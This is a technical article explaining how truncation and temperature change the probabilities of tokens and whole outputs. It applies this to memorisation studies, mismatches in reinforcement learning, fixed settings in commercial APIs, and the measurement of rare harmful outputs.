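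A low temperature can improve results about as much as truncation. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) ran the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the same school mathematics problems, choosing each answer by a vote over eight attempts. Accuracy was 31.6% with raw sampling, 40.9% with epsilon-sampling and 41.3% with a temperature of 0.6 and no truncation. On programming problems, the chance that at least one of eight attempts worked was 33.5%, 47.6% and 48.2% for the same three settings.

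Truncation also limits the possible outputs to a set that a program can search. Li, Zenn and colleagues picture the outputs as a tree that branches only where two or more tokens survive. Post-trained models usually put most of their probability on a few tokens, so few survive at most steps and the tree is much smaller than the vocabulary would suggest. Their program first follows the top token at every step to produce one complete answer. It then returns to the most probable untried branch and repeats the process, without generating the same answer twice. When epsilon-sampling determined which tokens survived, this search raised the mathematics score from 40.9% to 44.1% and the programming score from 47.6% to 52.4%.

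## What truncation does to log-probability ratios

The 9.2-nat log-ratio in the two-prompt example compares raw probabilities, but users see tokens drawn from the sampling probabilities. The log-ratio of the sampling probabilities can be almost the same, very different, infinite or undefined, depending on whether the token is in the allowed set after each prompt.

### One token, four cases

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be a token's raw probabilities after prompts A and B, $q_A$ and $q_B$ its sampling probabilities, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ the kept mass. Each sampling probability of a surviving token is its raw probability divided by the kept mass. If the token survives after both prompts, then

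$$\log\frac{q_B}{q_A} = \log\frac{p_B}{p_A} - \log\frac{Z_B}{Z_A}$$

The log-ratio of the sampling probabilities is the raw one minus the difference in log kept mass. If the token is outside the allowed set after either prompt, at least one of the logarithms is minus infinity:

| | In the allowed set after B | Outside it after B |
|---|---|---|
| **In the allowed set after A** | raw log-ratio minus the difference in log kept mass | minus infinity |
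| **Outside it after A** | plus infinity | undefined |

Under top-p with $p = 0.95$, the kept mass is between 0.95 and 1, so the correction for it is small, at most about 0.05 nats. Top-k has no such limit, because the top $k$ tokens can have nearly all the probability in one context and less than half in another. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a token is the second most likely after both prompt A and prompt B. After prompt A, the top token has probability 0.25 and this one has 0.20, so the kept mass is 0.45 and the token's sampling probability is 0.44. After prompt B, the top token has 0.70 and this one has 0.25, so the kept mass is 0.95 and the token's sampling probability is only 0.26, even though its raw probability is higher than after prompt A.

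### A large change that nobody sees

Top-p with $p = 0.95$ is a realistic setting. NVIDIA, for example, recommends it for running one of DeepSeek's models. At this setting, top-p keeps a token at $10^{-5}$ only if that token and all the less likely ones together have more than 5% of the probability, which is not the case in most contexts. In those contexts, top-p deletes the example's token after both prompts, so the 10,000-fold rise in its raw probability changes nothing for the user.

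Suppose a token has probability 0.04 after prompt A and 0.06 after prompt B, and one other token has the rest. After prompt A, the other token has 0.96, which exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.95 on its own, so top-p removes the first token. After prompt B, the other token has only 0.94, so top-p keeps both. The raw log-ratio is only 0.4 nats, but the first token never occurs after prompt A and occurs 6% of the time after prompt B.

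A token can cross the truncation cutoff even if its own probability stays the same. Suppose a token has probability 0.04 after both prompts, but after B the top token has only 0.90 and sixty others have 0.001 each. Top-p then keeps the top token, the 0.04 token, and ten of the sixty.

| Raw probability after A | Raw probability after B | Raw log-ratio (nats) | Sampling probability after A | Sampling probability after B |
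|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

Replacing the zeros with a small constant makes every log-ratio finite, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. In the middle row, a constant of $10^{-12}$ gives 24.8 nats and a constant of $10^{-6}$ gives 11.0. Reporting the two sampling probabilities is clearer.

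Near the cut-off, small errors in fairly large probabilities can determine whether an output is possible. If a model gives the top token 0.951 when its true probability is 0.949, no calibration test would detect the error, but top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would remove every other token. For a token at $10^{-5}$, an error in its own probability would usually have to be enormous to affect what users see.

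### Temperature stretches the ratio

Combining temperature with truncation gives one formula for a token that survives after both prompts:

$$\log\frac{q_B}{q_A} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p_B}{p_A} - \log\frac{S_B}{S_A}, \qquad S = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{A}} p(u)^{1/T}$$

The sum runs over the allowed set $\mathcal{A}$, or over the whole vocabulary if there is no truncation. At a temperature of 1, $S$ is the kept mass.

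A temperature of 0.5 doubles the raw log-ratio from 9.2 to 18.4 nats, before the correction. Without truncation, $S$ is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least the square of the top token's probability and at most 1. If the top token has at least half the probability after both prompts, $S$ is between 0.25 and 1 for both. The correction is then at most 1.4 nats in either direction, so the final log-ratio is between 17.0 and 19.8 nats.

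However, both probabilities become far smaller. If $S$ is 0.4 after both prompts, the token's probability falls from $10^{-9}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$ after A, and from $10^{-5}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ after B. The token is now a hundred million times more likely after B than after A, but even after B it occurs on average only once in four billion draws. The difference between the prompts has almost disappeared in practice, even though the log-ratio has grown.

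The temperature also scales any error in the log-ratio. If half of the original 9.2 nats came from an error that differed between the two contexts, half of the 18.4 nats also comes from that error.

A high temperature compresses the log-ratio, but the correction can be much larger. At a temperature of 2, the 9.2 nats become 4.6. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $S$ can range from 1, when one token has all the probability, to about 224, when all tokens are equally likely. The correction could therefore in principle reach 5.4 nats, more than the 4.6 nats that remain of the log-ratio. Even in less extreme cases, a log-ratio measured at a high temperature partly reflects how evenly the model spreads probability over all the other tokens after each prompt.

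### Whole outputs

For an output of several tokens, the corrections add up:

$$\log\frac{q_B(y)}{q_A(y)} = \log\frac{p_B(y)}{p_A(y)} - \sum_{t} \log\frac{Z_{B,t}}{Z_{A,t}}$$

This holds only if truncation keeps every token of the output at the step where that token is sampled. If truncation removes even one, the sampling probability of the whole output is zero, however likely the other tokens were.

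Truncation can raise one output's probability and make another output impossible, even if both have the same raw probability. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$. Top-p with $p = 0.95$ keeps all of them, since each has more than 5% of the probability, and top-k keeps them for any $k$ of at least 3, since no more than three tokens can have a probability of 0.3 or higher. If the kept mass is 0.95 at every step, the output's probability rises 2.8-fold, to $9.7 \times 10^{-11}$. An output with nineteen nearly certain tokens and one at $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$ has about the same raw probability, but top-p makes it impossible by removing the unlikely token.

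Temperature can also raise the probability of one output while lowering that of another with the same raw probability. Suppose each of the twenty tokens has probability 0.3 and the alternatives at each step are seven tokens at 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 raises each 0.3 to 0.56, so the output's probability rises to about $10^{-5}$. If the only alternative at each step is a single token at 0.7, each 0.3 falls to 0.16 and the output's probability falls to about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. Greedy decoding always produces the output in the first case and never in the second.

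Under top-p 0.95, the correction is at most 0.051 nats per token, but it accumulates and can reach 1 nat over 20 tokens and 51 nats over 1,000. A correction of 51 nats is as large as some effects measured on whole responses. In the comparison by Oyama and colleagues, including the prompt raised the log-probability of a response by 38 to 112 nats.

### Memorised text under top-k

Studies of memorisation provide the clearest real examples because they compute the probability of long, fixed texts under settings a user might choose. They usually give a model the start of a passage from its training text and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the next part exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with a probability. It computes the chance that a model given 50 tokens of a passage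 will write exactly the next 50 under top-k sampling with $k = 40$ and a temperature of 1.

One of their passages shows why the settings matter. Greedy decoding with Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens. The correct next token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding took another one and never returned to the original text. Under top-k, the whole passage had a probability of 16.2%. If an output has a sampling probability $q$, the number of attempts needed for a chance $P$ of seeing it at least once is

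$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-q)}$$

For this passage, 14 attempts give a 90% chance of generating it. If $q$ is zero, the denominator is zero and no number of attempts is enough. Hayes and colleagues also checked the formula by generating 1,000 texts for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched the computed ones.

They then applied the method to 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails in the training text. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them. Under top-k, the share rose with the number of attempts but never exceeded 9.04%. Truncation imposes a ceiling because it prevents sampling from ever producing a passage with a token outside the top 40. With raw sampling, the share would eventually reach 100%, but only after an impractically large number of attempts.

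Decoding settings can also reverse a comparison between two models. With greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same text. With top-k sampling, GPT-Neo reproduced more of them for any given number of attempts.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used the same settings to measure how much 14 models had memorised from 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage of 50 tokens as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. This is a high threshold for an exact string, because the token probabilities need a geometric mean of about 0.87. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.5%.

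Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some of them almost entirely. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%.

To check that unmemorised text would not reach the threshold by chance, they tested Llama models on books published after training ended. They excluded copyright notices and popular quotations because these appear in many places. For one novel, no remaining passage had a probability above $10^{-15}$, and with the longer prompts only one of about 62,000 passages reached $10^{-16}$. That passage was about 30 nats below the threshold. But 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.48, have a joint probability of about $10^{-16}$, so even this passage was not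 made of tokens from the far tail.

Cooper and colleagues also measured the same outputs under prompts of different lengths, from 25 to 800 tokens. Longer prompts pushed more passages over the threshold in books from the training text, although the gains levelled off. They made no difference for the new novel. Here a rise in log-probability corresponds to something a user could see, because the researchers computed it under a stated sampling rule and checked whether the final probability was high enough to matter.

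### One behaviour, many wordings

These studies ask about exact strings because copying is their subject. For most other purposes, people want to know about a behaviour, such as insulting the user or giving dangerous advice, that a model could express in many ways. Its probability is the sum over all the outputs that count as an instance of it:

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{B}} q(y \mid x)$$

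Suppose a behaviour can be worded in a million ways, each with a probability of $10^{-9}$, so that it occurs once in a thousand responses. If nine tenths of these wordings contain a token that truncation deletes, and the others become 2.8 times more likely, as in the example with twenty tokens, the behaviour's probability falls from 0.1% to 0.028%. Tracking a single wording would not measure this drop, because either its log-probability rises by about 1 nat or its probability falls to zero.

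The same applies to comparisons between prompts. Prompt B might make one wording 10,000 times more likely only because it suggests that wording, while the behaviour as a whole stays as rare as before.

Hayes and colleagues define a version of their measure that counts every text within a chosen distance of the original, but note that there may be far too many such texts to add up. Including near copies can make a large difference in practice. Cooper and colleagues cite later work of their own in which passages with a probability of around 0.1% often came out almost word for word in a single deterministic attempt. String distance is also a poor guide to behaviour, since two insults may share no words and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

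### Which log-probability the software returns

The program that runs a model can usually return a log-probability with each token, and this number may describe either the raw distribution or the one actually used for sampling. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, offers both. Its default mode returns values from the model's raw output, before temperature, penalties or truncation. Its "processed" mode returns them after all these steps. (Two further modes return the logits instead.)

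For the token that rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the raw log-probabilities are −3.2 and −2.8 nats, while the processed ones are minus infinity and −2.8. For the token in the two-prompt example, the raw values are −20.7 and −11.5, and both processed values are minus infinity. A user who sets top-p to 0.95 and leaves the log-probability mode at its default therefore sees finite log-probabilities for tokens that the sampler can never choose.

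Raw values are generally more useful for comparing prompts, and a user can often calculate the sampling probabilities from them. Under top-p 0.95 at a temperature of 1, the user adds up the probabilities of the most likely tokens until the total reaches 0.95, then divides each of those probabilities by the total. This requires the program to return enough tokens. The user can't recover a deleted token's raw probability from the processed distribution, which no longer contains that information.

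Processed values are the right ones for predicting how often an output will occur. At a temperature of zero, for example, the system will always choose the most likely token, even if that token's raw log-probability is −0.7, which is a probability of about 50%.

### Sampler mismatch in reinforcement learning

Confusing the two distributions has measurable costs in reinforcement learning. One program, the inference engine, writes responses, and another, the learner, uses their rewards to update the weights. The learner often needs to know how much more or less likely the current model is to write a token than the version that wrote it was:

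$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

This importance ratio compares one output under two models instead of two prompts, and truncation affects it in the same way. If the weights haven't changed, the ratio should be 1. But if the learner uses the raw probability while the engine returns the processed one, and the kept mass is 0.95, the ratio is 0.95. Over a 1,000-token response, the product of these ratios is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$.

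*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes a mismatch of this kind. The developers of a training system called PipelineRL moved to a new version of vLLM, which returned raw log-probabilities by default, while their learner was designed for processed ones. Training results soon diverged from the earlier ones. Switching to processed values removed the average error in the ratios, but to match the old results, the developers also had to change caching, the way the engine received new weights and the precision of the output layer.

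Even without truncation, the two programs disagree slightly because of the rounding differences described earlier. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive how such a disagreement affects the importance ratio. If the learner gives the sampled token a probability $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it, then

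$$r - 1 = (1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

A difference of 0.5 makes the ratio 1.65 for a token at 0.001 but only 1.0065 for one at 0.99. The size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on the model's confidence. However, Yu and colleagues arranged the data by $1-p$, which is practically 1 for tokens at both $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, so they tested confident tokens and could not distinguish between very unlikely ones. The largest disagreements came from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks these models use.

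Truncation is useful during training because it keeps the model from being trained on absurd tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains that truncation also breaks the assumptions behind importance ratios, since the old and current models no longer sample from the same set of tokens. DeepSeek therefore records the allowed set at every step and applies it to the current model during training, so that both probabilities in the ratio are rescaled over the same tokens. The report says that using this method with top-p kept the model's responses consistent in language.

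Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measured what happens without such a correction. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as for correct answers to mathematics problems.) Their starting point is that adding the same constant $c$ to the reward for every token should not matter. If the engine samples from the raw distribution, the effects cancel on average. If it samples from a truncated distribution $q$ while the learner uses the raw distribution $p$, they don't, and a step of size $\eta$ changes each logit on average by

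$$\Delta z_v = \eta\, c\,\bigl(q(v) - p(v)\bigr)$$

In the earlier five-token example (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01), top-p 0.9 keeps the first three tokens. With a positive constant, the logit changes are proportional to +0.032, +0.013, +0.005, −0.04 and −0.01. Training therefore lowers the logits of the two deleted tokens, even though neither appeared in any response. A negative constant reverses the signs and moves probability into the tail.

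Wang and colleagues prove how this affects entropy, at least for small steps. With top-k, top-p, min-p or a temperature below 1, a positive constant lowers the entropy of the raw distribution and a negative one raises it. With a temperature above 1, these effects reverse.

Such a constant can arise unintentionally from differences in response length. One common training method samples several responses to each problem and scores each by its reward minus the group's average. These scores sum to zero over responses but not over tokens. Suppose a correct response has 500 tokens and a score of +0.5, and a wrong one has 1,500 tokens and a score of −0.5. The average over tokens is −0.25. Since wrong answers tend to be longer, the average is usually negative, which pushes entropy up. The average also depends on how developers treat responses that hit the length limit. Counting them as failures made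 it about −0.08 in the main experiments. Leaving them out of the update, while still including them in the group's average reward, made it about +0.30.

The main experiments trained a Qwen model with two billion weights on mathematics problems for 15 steps, using groups of eight responses. Under top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95, entropy rose by 0.0119 nats per step when overlong responses counted as failures and fell by 0.0094 when they were left out. With no truncation, the difference between these two rules was only 3% as large and had the opposite sign. The difference was similarly small when the learner rescaled its probabilities over the allowed set, which is essentially DeepSeek's method. This is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the drift, because rescaling left the truncation in place and removed only the disagreement between the two programs.

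Importance ratios, the usual remedy for a mismatch, left 98% of the difference. The formula for kept mass explains why. The ratio for a surviving token with unchanged weights is

$$\frac{p(v)}{p(v)/Z} = Z$$

The ratio is the same for every surviving token in a given context, so it multiplies the drift by $Z$ without changing its direction. The kept mass $Z$ averaged 0.99 in these experiments, so the drift barely shrinks. Deleted tokens never appear in the responses, and reweighting the tokens that do appear cannot make up for their absence. If the engine returns raw log-probabilities, as vLLM does by default, the ratio is 1 and corrects nothing.

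The drift also affected accuracy. Wang and colleagues took a model with nine billion weights from an earlier run without a correction, when it answered 78.7% of unseen problems correctly. They trained it for ten more steps under different conditions, four times each:

| Sampling during training | Correction | Accuracy afterwards | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | none | 75.3% | +0.215 |
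| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | average score over tokens set to zero | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | learner rescales over the allowed set | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| No truncation | none | 84.0% | +0.007 |
| No truncation | average score over tokens set to zero | 84.2% | +0.009 |

With truncated sampling, average accuracy was more than eight points higher with either correction than with none, and the difference was positive in all four repetitions. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, part of the gain may be recovery from damage done in the earlier run, so a model trained correctly from the start might show a smaller difference. The starting accuracy is uncertain by a few points because it comes from a single evaluation, but the comparison between the first row and the others does not depend on it.

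In longer runs with the smaller model, when overlong responses counted as failures, the uncorrected learner's accuracy fell from about 46% to 28% after 25 training steps and to zero after 50. Setting the average score to zero only delayed the collapse, with accuracy reaching 56% at step 25 but dropping to 23% by step 50. The collapse occurs because failed responses contain more positions where the model is uncertain, and truncation deletes more of the probability there. Pushing probability into the tail at those positions makes truncation delete more next time, which strengthens the next push. A learner that rescaled over the allowed set reached 69% accuracy after 100 training steps.

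The size of the effect varies between models. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct changed in the predicted directions, but its entropy changed only about an eighth as much as the smaller Qwen model's.

Decoding settings used during reinforcement learning can alter the weights and so change the raw probability of every tail token. Correcting the mismatch does not make the tail more accurate. When the learner rescales over the allowed set, the logit of a deleted token gets no direct update, though its raw probability still changes through the updates for other tokens. A probability of $10^{-5}$ in such a model therefore mostly reflects earlier training.

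Few developers say enough for outsiders to know which of these situations applies. Wang and colleagues surveyed 19 training programs, three inference engines, and 123 technical reports and published recipes. In their main count, 55 reports and recipes disclosed how they sampled during training, and seven of these had an uncorrected mismatch, five from truncation and two from temperature. Another 50, including most of the reports on large models, gave no sampling details. Default settings can cause a mismatch. The training program ROLL, for example, samples by default with a temperature of 0.95, a top-p of 0.7 and a top-k of 50, and its learner corrects for neither the temperature nor the truncation.

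## What users of deployed models can encounter

For several years, developers using commercial models could choose the temperature, top-k and top-p for each request. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer allow this for many of their newest models. Those models also don't return log-probabilities, except for some OpenAI models with reasoning turned off. Whether an improbable output can reach a user therefore depends on settings that outsiders cannot change and may not know.

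### Fixed settings

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. In its *Claude Platform release notes* (7 October 2026), Anthropic warns that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5 for this reason, and in its *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* it recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Developers can no longer set temperature to zero to get repeatable answers, but Anthropic notes that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

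Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software, gives the default top-p as 0.99. For the newer models, the system rejects temperatures below 1 and lowers anything above 1 to 1. It never returns log-probabilities. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation for the Ruby programming language differs slightly in listing any top-p of 0.99 or more as acceptable "for backwards compatibility". The system might accept a value without applying it, so a tester who sent a top-p of 1 could not be sure that truncation was off.

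At these settings the kept mass is at least 0.99, so a surviving token's log-ratio between two prompts shifts by at most 0.01 nats.

The effect on the tail is much larger. A token with probability $10^{-5}$ survives only if more than 1,000 tokens are at or below that probability, which can happen in an open-ended context but not where one word is nearly certain. For a token at $10^{-9}$, the requirement is more than ten million, so this setting always deletes it. In the two-prompt example, the token can never appear after prompt A but may be able to after prompt B. The ordinary 26-word sentence, with a probability of 0.45 for each word, also has a raw probability of about $10^{-9}$, but it survives and becomes up to 30% more likely.

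According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company had lowered its default top-p cut-off from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models by October 2025. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.995 and one other token has the remaining 0.005. The second token came up about once in 200 draws under the old default but never does under the new one, although the model's weights and raw probabilities have not changed.

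According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can use temperature, top-p and log-probabilities only when the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The log-probabilities therefore describe a model that answers without reasoning. They cover at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which will rarely include a token with a probability of $10^{-5}$.

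The guide does not give the values that apply when developers cannot set them, so the system might sample from the whole distribution or delete a large part of the tail. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted the error message returned by a request for a temperature of 0.1 on an older model, GPT-5 nano. The message gave 1 as the only supported value, which establishes the temperature for that model but not how much of the tail, if any, is deleted.

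Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its decoding settings, so two services with the same weights can differ in which tokens their users can see. NVIDIA's recommended top-p of 0.95 and Unsloth's recommended min-p of 0.05 for DeepSeek models both remove a token with probability $10^{-5}$ in most contexts.

OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k in requests to Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A tester who sets the temperature to zero there could easily believe that the answers came from greedy decoding when the model had sampled them at its default settings.

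### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Developers cannot turn this off in Claude Opus 5.5, and by default they receive the reasoning as an empty field (Anthropic, *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*). They can ask for a summary, but nobody could use it to compute a probability because it is not the text that the model sampled. Anthropic bills for the hidden tokens, so developers can see how many there were.

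The model samples each reasoning token, and the answer depends on all of them. If $r$ is the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the probability that a user who sends prompt $x$ receives $y$ is

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_r q(r \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over every passage of reasoning the model could write. A log-probability computed for the answer directly after the prompt leaves out the reasoning, so it can be far too high or far too low.

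Suppose a model reasons before it answers, and in 99.99% of responses truncation removes the first token of a particular answer. In the other 0.01%, the reasoning takes an unusual turn, and the answer then has a probability of one half. Users would receive this answer about once in 20,000 responses. A researcher who looked at only one typical passage of reasoning would conclude that the answer was impossible.

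Reasoning also gives the model many more chances to draw an unlikely token. Suppose the bad tokens in the allowed set have a total probability of 0.01% at every step. The chance of drawing at least one is 5% in a 500-token answer. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the chance of drawing one in either the reasoning or the answer is 65%. Many of these errors will do no harm, since a model can notice a mistake in its reasoning and correct it before answering.

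A model's hidden reasoning can go wrong without the user seeing it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that cause extremely long responses. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached their limit of about 20,000 tokens, the reasoning used all the tokens and the model returned no visible text.

### From a probability to a number of cases

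Let $q$ be the sampling probability of an output in one response and $N$ the number of responses. The expected number of cases is $Nq$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Nq}$$

An output with a sampling probability $q$ of $10^{-9}$ occurs on average once in a billion responses, and a billion responses have a 63% chance of containing it at least once. If truncation always deletes one of the output's tokens, $q$ is zero and the output never occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) approximates the chance of at least one occurrence in $N$ responses as $Nq$. This works well when $Nq$ is small, but at $Nq = 1$ it gives 100% instead of 63%.

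The calculation is easy to misuse. $q$ applies to one prompt, so $N$ must count only the responses to that prompt. A company that answers billions of requests a day may receive a particular prompt very rarely.

| Sampling probability | Prompt sent 1,000 times a day | Prompt sent a billion times a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deleted) | never | never |
| $10^{-9}$ | once in about 2,700 years | once a day |
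| $10^{-5}$ | once in 100 days | 10,000 times a day |

For a whole service, the expected number of cases is the sum over all prompts:

$$\sum_x N_x\, q(y \mid x)$$

A few risky prompts can dominate this sum. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. For Microsoft's model Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ when one request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 0.0015 when it asked for ways to "belittle" someone. The two wordings ask nearly the same question, but the log-ratio of their estimates is 19.5 nats. At these rates, a thousand people using the second wording would receive more harmful answers on average (1.5) than a billion people using the first (0.005).

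The comparison exaggerates the usual effect of rewording, because the second version is the worst of the 25. The lower estimate is also far too low for the researchers to check by direct sampling. Even so, a difference of many nats between two prompts may be due as much to their exact wording as to their subject.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the highest risk among new prompts. If a share $F$ of prompts have a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. If one prompt in a thousand exceeds the threshold, 5,000 new prompts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts worked well when the researchers estimated risks on 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request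 could fall on both sides. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests is probably harder.

Filters can make users see an output less often than the model samples it. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs alongside safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request. If a filter blocks 99% of the occurrences of an output with a sampling probability of $10^{-5}$, users see it at a rate of $10^{-7}$. Filters can also interfere with tests. Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from random combinations of tokens, and the provider's filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts they sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

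### Measuring what users encounter

The most direct measurement is to send the prompt many times through the service users have, with the same settings, and count how often the output appears. Tests with other settings can be very misleading. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at a temperature of 1. A language model judged which responses were harmful.

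| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge, which had 10,000 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. The result for OLMo helps limit how much of the increase such false alarms could explain. If all of its 17.9% were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be about one in 50,000 responses. At the same error rate, false alarms would affect only about 18% of Llama 3.1 8B's requests, compared with the 74% observed. For rarer behaviours, though, the judge becomes the main obstacle, because at that error rate it would produce about twenty false alarms for every real case of a behaviour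 that occurs once in a million responses.

Often the count is zero. This does not show that the output is impossible, but it does put an upper limit on its probability. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

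Zero cases in 10,000 samples therefore mean, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below about 0.0003. The probability could be 0.0001, $10^{-9}$ or exactly zero. When there are some cases, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives both a lower and an upper limit. For ten cases in 10,000 samples, these are about 0.0005 and 0.0018.

Lowering the limit soon becomes expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so a 500-token answer costs one cent, not counting the prompt and the reasoning. At that price, the 300,000 answers needed for a limit of $10^{-5}$ cost $3,000, and the three billion needed for a limit of $10^{-9}$ cost $30 million.

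Sampling is even less suited to confirming a large log-ratio. Suppose the token in the two-prompt example survives after both prompts, and a tester draws three million samples after each. The tester should see the token about 30 times after prompt B and never after prompt A. This would be strong evidence that prompt B makes the token more likely, but the true ratio could be anything above about 10. Confirming a 10,000-fold difference would take several billion samples after prompt A, enough to see the token several times.

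The $3/n$ rule also assumes independent samples, and Anthropic's text watermark may make samples less independent. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of the usual random numbers, to choose between suitable words. It gives "nubilous" as an example of a word the watermark would not make Claude choose, so the watermark should not bring back tokens that truncation has deleted. But if the key and the preceding words fully determined a choice, repeating the prompt would produce the same choice every time. A word with a probability of $10^{-5}$ would then appear after one in 100,000 different contexts instead of once in 100,000 repetitions. The article does not specify how much other randomness there is, so testers should check that repeated answers vary before counting them as separate samples.

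Rare-output estimators reach lower probabilities by making rare events common and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They draw $k$ answers $x_i$ from the altered model and estimate the original model's probability of a harmful answer as

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

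where $p$ is an answer's probability under the original model, $s$ is its probability under the altered one, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If half of the answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is $10^{-4}$. They report that 500 samples are enough at about this level, and that the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It requires the model's weights, and their experiments use a temperature of 1. For a service that truncates, $p$ must be the sampling probability, or the estimate will include answers that users can never receive. The method of Eshra and colleagues needs only the responses, but it measures the share of prompts from an artificial distribution that cause extreme behaviour. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the worst tenth, generates variations on them and repeats,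 so that each round makes the estimated probability ten times smaller. With 3,700 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, it put the probability of a response of at least 6,000 tokens at 0.00023. Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding for open-weight models and the providers' default settings for the two commercial ones, and they warn that their figures do not show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

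### Reporting a large log-ratio

A log-ratio of 9.2 nats could describe a rise from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ or from 0.00005 to 0.5, so a report needs to give both absolute probabilities. It should also give the token's rank after each prompt, so that readers can tell whether a given top-k setting would keep the token. For top-p at a temperature of 1, readers need the total probability of all the more likely tokens, because the token is kept only if that total is below the threshold.

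For the settings in use, the report should state whether the token is in the allowed set after each prompt and how large the kept mass is, so that readers can convert raw probabilities into sampling probabilities. The report should also list the temperature, every truncation rule and the order in which the software applies them, along with the model version, the date and whether the model reasons before it answers.

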